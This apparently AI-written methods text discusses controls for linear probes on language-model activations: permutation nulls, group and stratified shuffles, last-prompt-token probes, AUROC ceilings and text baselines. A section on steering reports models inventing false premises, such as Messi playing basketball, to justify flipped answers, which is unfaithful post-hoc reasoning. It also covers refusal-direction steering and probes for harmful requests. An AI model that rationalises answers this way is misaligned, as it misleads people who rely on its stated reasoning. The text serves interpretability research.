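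Selectivity describes a probe together with a particular set of activations, as Hewitt and Liang's results suggest. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They took this as a sign that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Selectivity is a fair way to choose between a linear probe and a neural network on the same layer, but it is poorly suited to ranking methods as different as an external classifier and a trained prefix. The random model is also a flawed test of the prefix, which works only by steering the model's later layers. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in an untrained model may prevent the prefix from learning at all.

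### Shuffling whole groups

Most correctness probes make one prediction per response, so it makes more sense to assign random labels by prompt than by word. The same prompt can appear on both sides of a split. If all responses to a prompt get the same random label, the control task tests for leakage between related examples.

Suppose a researcher samples ten responses to each of 200 prompts, half of which contain a false premise. The researcher probes the activation at the last prompt token for whether the prompt contains a false premise, so all ten responses to a prompt have the same activation and label. The researcher then divides the 2,000 responses into five folds at random. Suppose also that the activations identify the prompt but carry no general sign of a false premise.

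For each test response, most of the other responses to the same prompt are then in the training set, with the same activation and label. With only 200 distinct activations in thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can fit all 200 labels exactly and will repeat them on the test set. Its AUROC is 1.0, although it has learned nothing that would help with a new prompt.

If the researcher shuffles the labels response by response, each prompt gets a mixture of labels and the score falls to about 0.5. With 100 shuffles the p-value is 1/101, and the researcher concludes that the probe works. If the researcher instead shuffles the 200 labels among the prompts, so that each prompt's ten responses still share a label, the probe memorises the new labels as easily as the old ones and again scores 1.0. The real score is then no better than the shuffled scores, which reveals the leak.

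| Split | Real labels | Shuffled response by response | Shuffled prompt by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| By response | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| By prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All values are averages, and a strong penalty on the weights would lower the 1.0s somewhat. Later in the reasoning, responses to the same prompt no longer have identical activations, but the activations may still be similar enough for a probe to recognise the prompt.

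Splitting by prompt removes the leak, but the researcher should still shuffle by prompt because the 2,000 responses contain only 200 independent labels. By the formula for the AUROC of a random ranking, shuffling by prompt gives a null with a standard deviation of about 0.041. Shuffling by response treats all 2,000 labels as independent and gives a standard deviation of about 0.013. A worthless probe would score 0.54 or higher about one time in six, since that score is about one standard deviation above the mean of the correct null. Against the narrower null, the same score would be three standard deviations above the mean and would look highly significant.

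When responses to the same prompt can have different labels, as in the example of right and wrong answers, the researcher can move each prompt's ten labels as a block. All ten labels from a prompt with three errors then move together to another prompt. The researcher can swap blocks only between prompts that have the same number of responses.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a leak of this kind in their own data. They studied the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, a small open model. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token and converts the model's final activation into a score for each token. Their probe took these rows as input, not activations, and predicted WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. They first split the tokens at random, so "dog" could be in the training set and "Dog" in the test set. Of 3,249 positive test tokens, 1,199 (37%)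 had a variant of the same word in the training set.

Grouping the variants lowered the median balanced accuracy at the end of training slightly, from 0.874 to 0.841. But one category, nouns for relations, fell to 0.500 at every stage of training. Its 24 tokens came from only 14 words, and its earlier score had come entirely from variants of the same word appearing on both sides of the split. He and colleagues had also run shuffled-label controls, but those assigned labels token by token, so "Dog" and "dog" could receive different labels and the control could not reveal the problem. A shuffle that gave all variants of a word the same label could have revealed it.

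The same reasoning applies to comparisons between probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained a probe on each of 25 tasks and tested it on the other 24, which gave 600 scores per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks that need the same type of reasoning and 0.65 between tasks that need different types. Each task contributes to 48 of the 600 scores, so the scores are not independent. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks rather than among the scores. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

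A sequence with a label at every token is also a group. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) probed small models for the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets. The depth changes by one at every bracket, so shuffling the labels one position at a time would create label sequences that no string of brackets could have. Swapping whole label sequences between strings of the same length avoids this.

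Such an exchange also keeps any link between position and label. The depth is 1 after the first bracket, even after the second, odd after the third, and so on. A probe that detected only whether a position was odd or even could rule out about half of the possible depths, even after the exchange. The null would therefore be above chance even with a clean split. A high score under a group shuffle is a reason to look for a regularity that survived the shuffle, which may be a leak or a confound.

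### Shuffling within strata of a suspected confound

A researcher can also deliberately preserve a confound by dividing the examples into strata, such as short and long prompts, and shuffling labels only within each stratum. The share of positives in each stratum stays the same, so the confound predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the real ones. Within each stratum, the shuffle removes any other differences between positives and negatives.

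In the invented example of right and wrong answers, hard prompts had five times as many errors as easy ones. If the researcher shuffles labels separately within the hard prompts and within the easy prompts, that ratio stays the same, and a probe that can separate hard from easy still scores about 0.74 on the shuffled labels. The real score of 0.85 has to be judged against that baseline. A probe with a real score of 0.74 would easily beat the plain shuffle's baseline but not this one. The researcher should also keep each prompt's ten labels together, swapping one hard prompt's labels as a block with another's.

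Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) developed this into a formal method, the restricted permutation test, in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*. Their classifiers identified people with Parkinson's disease from motion-sensor recordings of their walking. The participants with the disease were usually older than those without it, and more of them were women. Age and sex also affect how people walk, so a classifier could do well by detecting age and sex rather than the disease.

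They formed six strata from sex and three age bands. In each run they shuffled the diagnoses within these strata, separately in the training and test sets, then refitted the classifier and scored it on the shuffled test labels. The null distributions of AUROC for logistic regression and for a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) were both centred near 0.7, so age and sex alone were enough to reach that score. The AUROCs with the real diagnoses were above 0.81, so there was still some evidence of a signal from the disease.

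To estimate how good the classifier would be without the confound, Chaibub Neto and colleagues rescale the difference between the real score and the restricted null:

AUROC_u = 0.5 + (AUROC − m) · (s₀ / s)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the restricted null, and s₀ is the standard deviation of the plain one. The result was about 0.66. Adding the unscaled difference, 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11, to 0.50 would have given about 0.61. The estimate is higher because the restricted null was narrower than the plain one, so a difference of 0.11 was a larger number of standard deviations.

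It would be misleading to treat this as a clean division of the score into disease and age.

The restricted null measures what the classifier learns when age and sex are all it can learn. A classifier trained on the real diagnoses may rely on age and sex more or less than that. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also stress that the estimate doesn't correct the classifier, which still uses age and sex whenever they help.

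The method can check whether a correction has worked. Matching participants so that those with and without the disease had similar ages and sexes moved the restricted null back to 0.5, and the observed and estimated scores agreed. Weighting the participants, a common alternative that keeps the whole dataset, moved the null towards 0.5 but left clear signs of confounding.

Wide strata make a confound look weaker than it is. With two age bands, divided at 58, the restricted null was much lower than with four, because people within a band still differed in age and the shuffle destroyed that part of the link between age and the disease. Adding a fifth band made no difference.

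Strata can also be too narrow. Shuffling changes nothing in a stratum that has one example or whose examples all have the same label. If every stratum were like that, each shuffled run would repeat the real one and the p-value would be 1, however good the probe. The narrowest useful stratum in a study with repeated sampling is a single prompt. Shuffling the ten labels within each prompt preserves each prompt's error rate, so a real score above this null is evidence of information about the particular response. A probe at the last prompt token could never pass this test, because a prompt's ten responses all have the same activation there and exchanging their labels changes nothing.

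### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls that illustrate the difference between a control task and a shuffle within strata. They had a language model solve a question step by step and saved the activation at each token of its reasoning. They then gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activation at the end of that prompt with a saved one. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label, keeping all activations from one question in the same fold. The probe's mean AUROC over the 25 tasks was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

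Position was an obvious confound because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could estimate how far along the reasoning was and predict the usual success rate at that point.

Their origin control adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task, using positions instead of words. It gives every activation at a given position the same random label and keeps the overall success rate the same. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but which questions succeed there is random.

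| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probe can extract some information about position. But the control's labels follow an arbitrary pattern, so its score of 0.615 doesn't measure how much position helps with the real labels. The within-position control shows that position helps very little, since success rates by position were enough for scores of only 0.552 on Llama and 0.532 on Qwen. Position is therefore a poor explanation for the real scores.

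Differences between questions are a better explanation for the probe's accuracy, and neither control tests for them. Some questions may have many recovering activations and others few. Shuffling within a position moves labels between questions, which removes this pattern along with any signal the probe is meant to detect. A probe that detected only how easy a question was would therefore beat both controls. Splitting the folds by question wouldn't prevent this, since signs of difficulty can carry over to new questions. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve its share of recovering activations and provide a baseline that accounts for these differences.

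Two details could matter more if the gap were smaller. The control probes reused the regularisation strength chosen for the real probe instead of selecting it again on the shuffled labels. The reported selectivities are also differences in AUROC, which alone don't show whether a gap exceeds chance. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes. That probe scored 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across the five folds.

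### Matching on several properties at once

A confound may also be a combination of properties. He and colleagues suspected that their probe for WordNet categories might rely on how common a token was, its length, the size of its row in the matrix, whether it began with a space, or its type, such as lowercase word or number. They sorted the tokens into bins by these properties and shuffled the category labels within each bin. In a second control, they replaced each category's tokens with random tokens from matching bins, relaxing the match when a bin was empty.

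They ran 20 shuffles per category. By training step 512 of 143,000, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both nulls, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. If the categories carried no information beyond the matched properties, we would expect only about two of the 35 to pass a given threshold by chance.

The thresholds were above the chance level of 0.5. At the end of training, the median balanced accuracy was 0.874, which was 0.272 above the median threshold of about 0.60. The thresholds were above chance partly because they were set at a high percentile on small categories, and the matched properties may also have contributed. He and colleagues also trained a probe on those properties alone, which predicted some categories well early in training. From step 512 onwards, the probe on the matrix rows had the higher median accuracy.

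He and colleagues ran these controls on the original random split and did not rerun them after grouping the variants of each word. They compared the grouped scores with the old thresholds, and 32 of the 35 categories still passed at step 512. A complete test would move all variants of a word together and exchange them only with words of similar frequency and length.

### Which shuffle exposes which fault

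The expected scores below are averages for a probe at a fixed layer. They are AUROC values, except for the control task, which Hewitt and Liang scored by accuracy.

| Shuffle | What it preserves | Fault it can expose | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label separately | The number of positives and negatives | Leakage from a step that used the labels, if every shuffled run repeats that step | 0.5, or higher if the step leaks |
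| One random label per word | Every occurrence of a word has the same label | A probe that can memorise words | Between a constant guess and the ceiling, depending on the probe and the activations |
| Whole groups, such as all responses to a prompt | The labels within each group | Related examples on both sides of the split | 0.5 with a group split and no surviving confound, up to 1.0 with a leak |
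| Within strata of a suspected confound | The share of positives in each stratum | A score that the confound could produce by itself | 0.5 if the confound doesn't predict the label, otherwise up to the score it allows (0.74 for difficulty in the invented example) |
| One random label per position | Every activation at a position has the same label | Activations that reveal their position | 0.5 if the probe can't detect position, otherwise higher |

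## Probing at the last token of the prompt

Researchers use a probe at the last prompt token as a control when they claim that a signal arises during the model's reasoning, in which case the probe should score low. They also use it to show that the model's answer, or its success, is predictable in advance. The probe is then the main result and should score high. For either use, they need to know exactly which token the activation comes from and how much of the outcome the prompt can determine.

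### Which token the probe uses

Chat software wraps the user's question in a template, fixed text that marks whose turn it is, so a prompt usually ends with several template tokens. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists these endings for several model families. In Qwen2.5, the question is followed by an end-of-turn marker, a newline, a start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" and another newline. The last prompt token is therefore a newline for every question.

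Jalal-Kamali calls the last token of the prompt the generation-onset position. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives three reasons for probing there: the activation summarises the whole prompt, it is one linear step away from the model's scores for the first answer token, and no generated text has affected it.

At layer 0, the residual stream holds only the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for each token. If every prompt ends in the same newline, this vector is the same for every example. The probe then gives every example the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the labels are. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any signal at a later layer must have come from earlier in the prompt.

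A layer-0 score of 0.5 is therefore chance by construction and gives no information about what the model has computed. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, also distinguishes comparisons that only check the implementation from baselines that could contain real signal.

A score other than 0.5 at layer 0 is more informative, because it means one of the researcher's assumptions is wrong. The last token may vary between prompts, as it can when a study uses the last token of the question itself. Or the model may add a position vector to each embedding, as GPT-2 does, so layer 0 reveals the length of the prompt. Most recent models apply position inside attention instead.

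The layer numbering may also be off by one. Kazei stores 29 vectors per question for a model with 28 layers, because the first vector is the embedding. If software calls the output of the first layer "layer 0", that output already includes one round of attention, so a score above 0.5 at that layer is not surprising.

Pooling predictions across cross-validation folds can also push the AUROC of a probe with constant input below 0.5. The probe can only predict the share of positives in its training set, which is lower when the test fold has more positives than average. Computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids this.

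### Indexing errors

If a prompt has n tokens, numbered from 0, its last token is n − 1 and the first generated token is n. The two are easy to confuse because the activation at n − 1 produces the prediction for token n. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B into refusing questions, most refusals began with "As". A refusal probe that read the activation one token late, at n, could be detecting only that word.

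Taking the last activation in a saved sequence causes a larger error if the sequence includes the response. The last position can also be wrong in a batch, because software pads shorter prompts to a common length. If the padding is on the right, a shorter prompt's row ends with a padding token.

Reasoning models often open their reasoning with a special marker, whose place differs between models. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' example for DeepSeek-R1, the marker is part of the template. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, record activations separately just before the first reasoning token and at that token. Probing one token late leaks nothing about the response if the model generates the same marker every time, but it may leak something if the first generated token varies.

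The layer-0 check catches some of these errors but not all. If the index lands on a newline in the middle of every response, the layer-0 vector is still constant and the score is still 0.5, but activations at later layers can contain information from all the text generated up to that point. A better check is to sample two responses to the same prompt and compare their activations at the last prompt token. These must be identical apart from rounding, and any larger difference means that they contain information from generated text.

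Template errors can also lower a score. Yen found that re-tokenizing an already templated prompt duplicated the start-of-text token. With this error, a probe on Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.534. Correcting it changed the selected layer and the score, but Yen doesn't interpret the corrected result because the Mistral runs had no null distribution.

Lugoloobi and colleagues use cross-validation to choose among the last few template tokens, along with the layer and the penalty on the weights. A shuffled-label control for such a probe has to repeat the search over tokens as well as layers.

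### The highest AUROC a prompt can support

A last-prompt-token probe gives every response to a prompt the same score, so it can't predict differences between those responses that arise from random sampling. The same limit applies to any predictor that uses only the prompt, even one that outputs each prompt's exact failure rate.

Suppose that half the prompts fail at rate r and the other half at rate 1 − r, where r is at least 0.5. The best possible predictor gives the higher score to the prompts that fail more often. A random failure comes from one of those prompts with probability r, and a random success does so with probability 1 − r. The predictor therefore orders a failure above a success with probability r², and the two tie with probability 2r(1 − r). Counting ties as half gives

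AUROC = r² + ½ · 2r(1 − r) = r

The ceiling is 0.90 when r = 0.9 and 0.60 when r = 0.6. If the model fails half the time on every prompt, no predictor that uses only the prompt can score above 0.5.

The same reasoning works for any mixture of failure rates. Let p and p′ be the rates of two randomly chosen prompts and p̄ the average rate. Then

ceiling = ½ + E|p − p′| / (4 p̄ (1 − p̄))

where E|p − p′| is the average absolute difference between the two rates.

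| Failure rates across prompts | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Every prompt 50% | 0.50 |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 0.60 |
| Half 50%, half 10% | 0.74 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.83 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.90 |
| Every prompt either 0% or 100% | 1.00 |

In the invented example of hard and easy questions (third row), the end-of-reasoning probe had an AUROC of 0.85, well above the ceiling of 0.74. If those two failure rates describe all the prompts, some of the probe's accuracy must come from the particular response.

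The last row applies when a model always picks its most likely next token (temperature 0). Each prompt then has a single response that either fails or doesn't, so sampling doesn't limit the score.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which studies how question difficulty distorts evaluations of reasoning, expresses the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

AUROC (pooled) = λ · AUROC (within prompts) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (between prompts)

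A predictor that sees only the question gives the same score to every attempt at a prompt, so all within-prompt comparisons are ties and the within-prompt part is exactly ½. The weight λ is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same prompt. This share was at most 2.5% in the invented example. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two parts for software agents by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.

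If a researcher samples ten responses to each prompt and puts the observed failure rates into the formula, the estimated ceiling tends to be too high, because random variation makes the prompts look more different than they are. When every prompt has a true failure rate of 50%, for example, the formula gives about 0.68 instead of 0.5. Ranking the prompts by their failure rate in five of the responses and scoring that ranking on the other five avoids this bias, but tends to underestimate the ceiling because five responses give a noisy ranking.

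Leaving out only the response being scored causes a different problem. If three of a prompt's ten responses are failures, each failure gets a score of 2/9 from the other nine responses and each success gets 3/9. Every failure then ranks below every success to the same prompt. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that the within-prompt AUROC of such a score is automatically 0, so the score is a poor reference for "no information about the response".

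### As a control and as a finding

Suppose the researcher in the invented example claims that signs of error build up while the model reasons. A last-prompt-token probe with an AUROC of 0.73 would show that most of the signal behind the 0.85 was present before any reasoning. A score near 0.5 would support the claim, provided the probe could have detected a signal at that position. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of a system that decides whether to intervene, a probe applied before reasoning began identified which of five types of intervention a situation called for with a balanced accuracy of 0.506. Probes with shuffled labels scored about 0.29, so the information the first probe detected didn't originate in the written reasoning.

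A researcher who reports a high probe score has to rule out other explanations for it. This means checking whether the model has computed something that a much simpler classifier couldn't get from the same text. The probe's reliance on the prompt is not a problem in itself, because everything in the activation comes from the prompt.

### Predicting success before generation

Di Cicco's probe for working code had an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To test whether the probe relied on length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the activation's 2,560 entries from the token count, using only the training tasks. Subtracting those predictions and refitting the probe gave an AUROC of 0.842.

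This procedure removes only linear effects of length, so nonlinear effects may have remained. But three nonlinear models given the token count scored no higher than 0.657, so length alone is a poor explanation for the score of 0.842. Difficulty is a much better explanation. The 444 tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe that could tell the tiers apart would probably score well. Shuffling the labels within each tier would show how well such a probe could do. Di Cicco also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks needed a long program.

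*No Answer Needed* (2025) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on others. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, generated answers at temperature 0, and took the activation at the last token of the question. Their probe needs no iterative fitting, since it only averages the activations for correctly answered questions and for incorrectly answered ones, then scores a new question by its position along the line between the two averages. They trained it on trivia questions and chose the layer using 10,000 questions reserved for that purpose.

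For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, which contain information about the question but none about the model answering it. On trivia, logistic regression on these embeddings slightly outperformed the probe. On new kinds of question, the probe beat the best baseline by 5 to 18 AUROC points for which country a city is in, 10 to 22 for birth years and 28 to 39 for simple arithmetic. They conclude that the probe found a signal about the model's own competence and that the text classifier relied on spurious correlations.

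The trivia result alone gives no reason to prefer the model's activations to the text. The transfer results do give one, but the researchers also fitted the methods differently, and a simple difference between averages may transfer better than a classifier with thousands of fitted weights.

No method worked well on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that correctness on facts and on arithmetic may correspond to different directions. But the probe's largest advantage was on simple arithmetic, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps. Random sampling can't explain the poor results, because at temperature 0 the prompt determines the answer.

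Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results on mathematics by training on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at temperature 0, their probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 across three sets of problems, against 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the question and 0.61 for the question's length. The probe's advantage was smaller on programming tasks, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the word classifier scored slightly higher than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

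They also ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, at three levels of reasoning effort. They sampled five answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if the most common answer was correct.

| Reasoning effort | Success rate | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.866 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 0.914 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

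The linear probe's score may decline because longer reasoning makes the outcome depend less on the prompt, which would lower the best score any probe could reach there. The neural network's score of 0.76 at high effort weakens this explanation. The network receives the same kind of activation, so its score suggests that the best possible score is at least about that high. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the signal remains but is harder for a linear probe to extract. This inference is tentative because the network's scores rise and fall without a clear pattern and only 8% of outcomes at high effort were failures.

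The advantage of probes over text baselines also varies between models. Kazei compared probes on small models with the strongest of four baselines built from the question, one of which included an annotator's difficulty category. On 784 factual questions, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness than the best baseline, which is less than the variation between folds. On two public trivia sets, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points.

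### Predicting answers and actions before reasoning

Another group of studies uses probes to predict what the model will answer or do, whether or not it is correct. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking a logical deduction, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activation at the final colon. They randomised which option was labelled A and which B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

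They fitted the probe on 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others. They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correct responses per model and task, to see how often the answer changed.

| Task | Probe AUROC across the five models | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in points | Answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2–14% |
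| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0–20% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0–2% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10–52% |

The AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Each figure is for the layer that scored best on the test questions, but with 500 test questions, choosing the layer this way would raise the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance only to about 0.55.

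Cox and colleagues sampled the responses at temperature 0.7, so the prompt-only ceiling applies, and an AUROC of 0.99 is possible only if resampling would rarely change the model's answer. The probe also predicted the models' mistakes. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right about anachronisms only 67.2% of the time, so a classifier that detected only the correct answer couldn't have come near the probe's AUROC of 0.988.

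The low AUROCs for logical deduction are harder to interpret, because a model may be able to reach its answer without written reasoning even when a linear probe at the last prompt token can't predict it well. Two of the Qwen models gave the same answer without the reasoning as with it in all 50 cases, although the probes on those models scored only 0.707 and 0.690. The models could, for example, compute the answer at the few tokens after the ellipsis. Cox and colleagues instead take the low AUROCs to mean that the models compute those answers during the reasoning.

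Esakkiraja and colleagues studied reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. They probed Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 in three.

Both benchmarks contain cues that the probe could easily use. In When2Call, the list of available tools may be empty, which nearly determines the model's decision. The researchers assembled the other benchmark from one collection in which no tool fits the request and another in which a tool does. Any difference in style between the collections would help predict the model's choice. A text classifier trained on the same prompts would show how much these cues contribute to the probe's accuracy.

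### What a high score can mean

A high score at the last prompt token could mean that the model has already computed its answer, that the activation reflects how hard the question is, or that it contains a surface cue that correlates with the label. The plausible explanations depend partly on the label. Difficulty could easily explain a probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly, but it helps little in predicting whether the answer will be yes or no. A model could also compute its answer early without its activations indicating whether that answer is right.

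Lugoloobi and colleagues provide the best evidence about difficulty. They used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition, with human difficulty measured from student results. Probes trained to predict human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, while probes trained to predict the models' own success rates reached only 0.40 to 0.64. Yet the probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a form of difficulty distinct from human difficulty.

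A comparison with human difficulty isn't enough to support that conclusion. The training labels were the model's own successes and failures, so any classifier trained on them learns something specific to that model, even if its only input is words. The probe scored 0.64 and the word classifier 0.47 for both Qwen2.5-Math models, which is better evidence that the activations add information.

### How far steering separates the explanations

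Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Cox and colleagues took the difference between the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers and added a multiple of it at every token after the prompt. They started from questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer. This often flipped the answer, and for most models and tasks it worked much more often than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction. The random vectors also flipped many answers, at rates that generally levelled off around 50%, as guessing would produce.

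The result is evidence against the probe relying only on a surface cue that the model ignores. If the probe's direction encoded only an irrelevant word in the question, adding it should have no more effect than adding a random vector. But the direction is the difference between two averages, so it includes everything that varies with the answer. One component might change the answer when added, while another accounts for most of the probe's accuracy.

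Steering doesn't establish that the model had settled on an answer before reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering continued through the tokens in which the model states its answer, so it may have biased those tokens directly. Esakkiraja and colleagues added their vector both while the model processed the prompt and during generation. Adding the vector only at the last prompt token, or stopping before the answer, would test this more directly.

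The reasoning that models wrote after steering gives some further evidence. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, some steered responses invented a false premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. The researchers argue that the coherent inventions show steering hadn't simply damaged the model's reasoning, and that the mismatched conclusions show steering affected the answer without going through the text. However, of the 200 randomly chosen responses they classified twice to check consistency, the first round put 108 in a category with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Damaged reasoning would produce this pattern, which became more common as steering got stronger.

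Cox and colleagues favour the modest interpretation that the probe may detect a judgement about the sentence, rather than the answer that follows from that judgement. They base this on converting the probe's directions into vocabulary tokens, which produced words such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. Steering can't easily distinguish the judgement from a chosen answer, because changing either would change the response.

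The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. On GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.9 for anachronisms, but steering had a negligible effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two models and, at the strongest setting, changed 11% to 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the push. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. This shows the effect was specific to their vector, although one unrelated vector is a narrower comparison than many random ones.

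Kazei found that adding a refusal direction to Qwen3-1.7B made every response open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse. Forcing the same opening without changing the model's activations produced refusals at the same rate. On this model, the direction seems to affect the first words of the response, and those words account for the refusals that follow.

None of these interventions tests the difficulty explanation for correctness probes, because they change which answer or action the model chooses. Kirin steered along directions from a correctness probe and found no improvement in the answers, as expected if the probe detected difficulty. A direction that represented the model's confidence could give the same result, since raising confidence need not supply a missing fact. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models which sometimes answered "I don't know" did so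 more often on questions that their probe marked as likely failures. Steering along that probe's direction and counting "I don't know" answers would test whether the model uses the signal, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

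## Classifiers that see only the prompt

A high score at the last prompt token doesn't show how much the model's own processing contributed. If most of the hard questions in a dataset contained the word "prove", a classifier that counted words could find them without running the model. Researchers test for this by fitting a classifier to the text of the prompts, with the same labels and splits as the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score alone is no evidence that the model's processing was needed.

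### Building a text baseline

Most text baselines start from word counts and give rare words more weight, a scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A common version gives a word that occurs c times in a prompt, and at least once in m of the n training prompts, the weight

(1 + ln c) · (1 + ln[(1 + n) / (1 + m)])

With 160 training prompts, a word that appears once in a prompt gets a weight of 1 if it appears in every prompt and 3.8 if it appears in only nine. The software then usually scales each prompt's weights so that long prompts don't dominate. A logistic regression learns one coefficient per word, just as a probe learns one per entry of the activation.

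Word counts ignore word order, but counting adjacent word pairs captures a little of it. Sequences of a few characters also capture the stems that different forms of a word share. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone.

A baseline can also use simple features of the prompt. Kazei fitted a baseline to eight such features, including the number of words, digits and capitalised words, and whether the question named a year. A second version added the subject area, and a third also added the annotator's difficulty category, which isn't part of the text but is available without running the model.

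The researcher should use the same folds for the baseline as for the probe, build the baseline's vocabulary from the training prompts only, and keep related prompts in the same fold. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Each fold held out a whole type of harmless prompt and its dangerous counterpart, so neither classifier could score well by remembering that type.

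### How strong the baseline has to be

The activation at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt, so a language model with a probe attached there is a classifier that sees only the prompt. A text classifier that computed the same activation could match any probe there. If a probe beats a text baseline, the label is therefore easier to extract from the activations than from the text by that particular method. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about mutual information implies the same for probes of grammar.

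What a probe result shows therefore depends on the baseline it beats. Di Cicco's probe for working code beat prompt length, which rules out very little. Word counts are a better baseline, but a classifier trained on them from 450 prompts learns about each word separately, so it has no coefficient for "grenade" if that word occurs only in the test set. The language model has learned from far more text that grenades resemble bombs. A probe could therefore beat word counts just by recognising the topic, which any reader of the prompt could do. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used text embeddings from a separate model, which are a stronger baseline because they also contain this kind of knowledge.

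A probe's lead over a prompt-only classifier depends on the test data as well as the baseline. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, using activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. On XSTest, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text classifier, which used character sequences, reached 0.728, while classifiers using single words and length reached 0.679 and 0.508. Tsatsos then applied the same probes and text classifier to 2,474 prompts from other sources, many of which sound harmful but are benign. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640, so the weakest probe led by only 0.03.

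At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which seems right. The text baseline alone could not have supported this conclusion, because a probe can respond to how alarming a whole request sounds without relying on any word that a simple classifier would pick up.

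### Counting only the gain over the best baseline

Kazei credits the activations only with the probe's gain over the strongest of the four baselines. The results are for Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, some of which concern events after the model's training cutoff.

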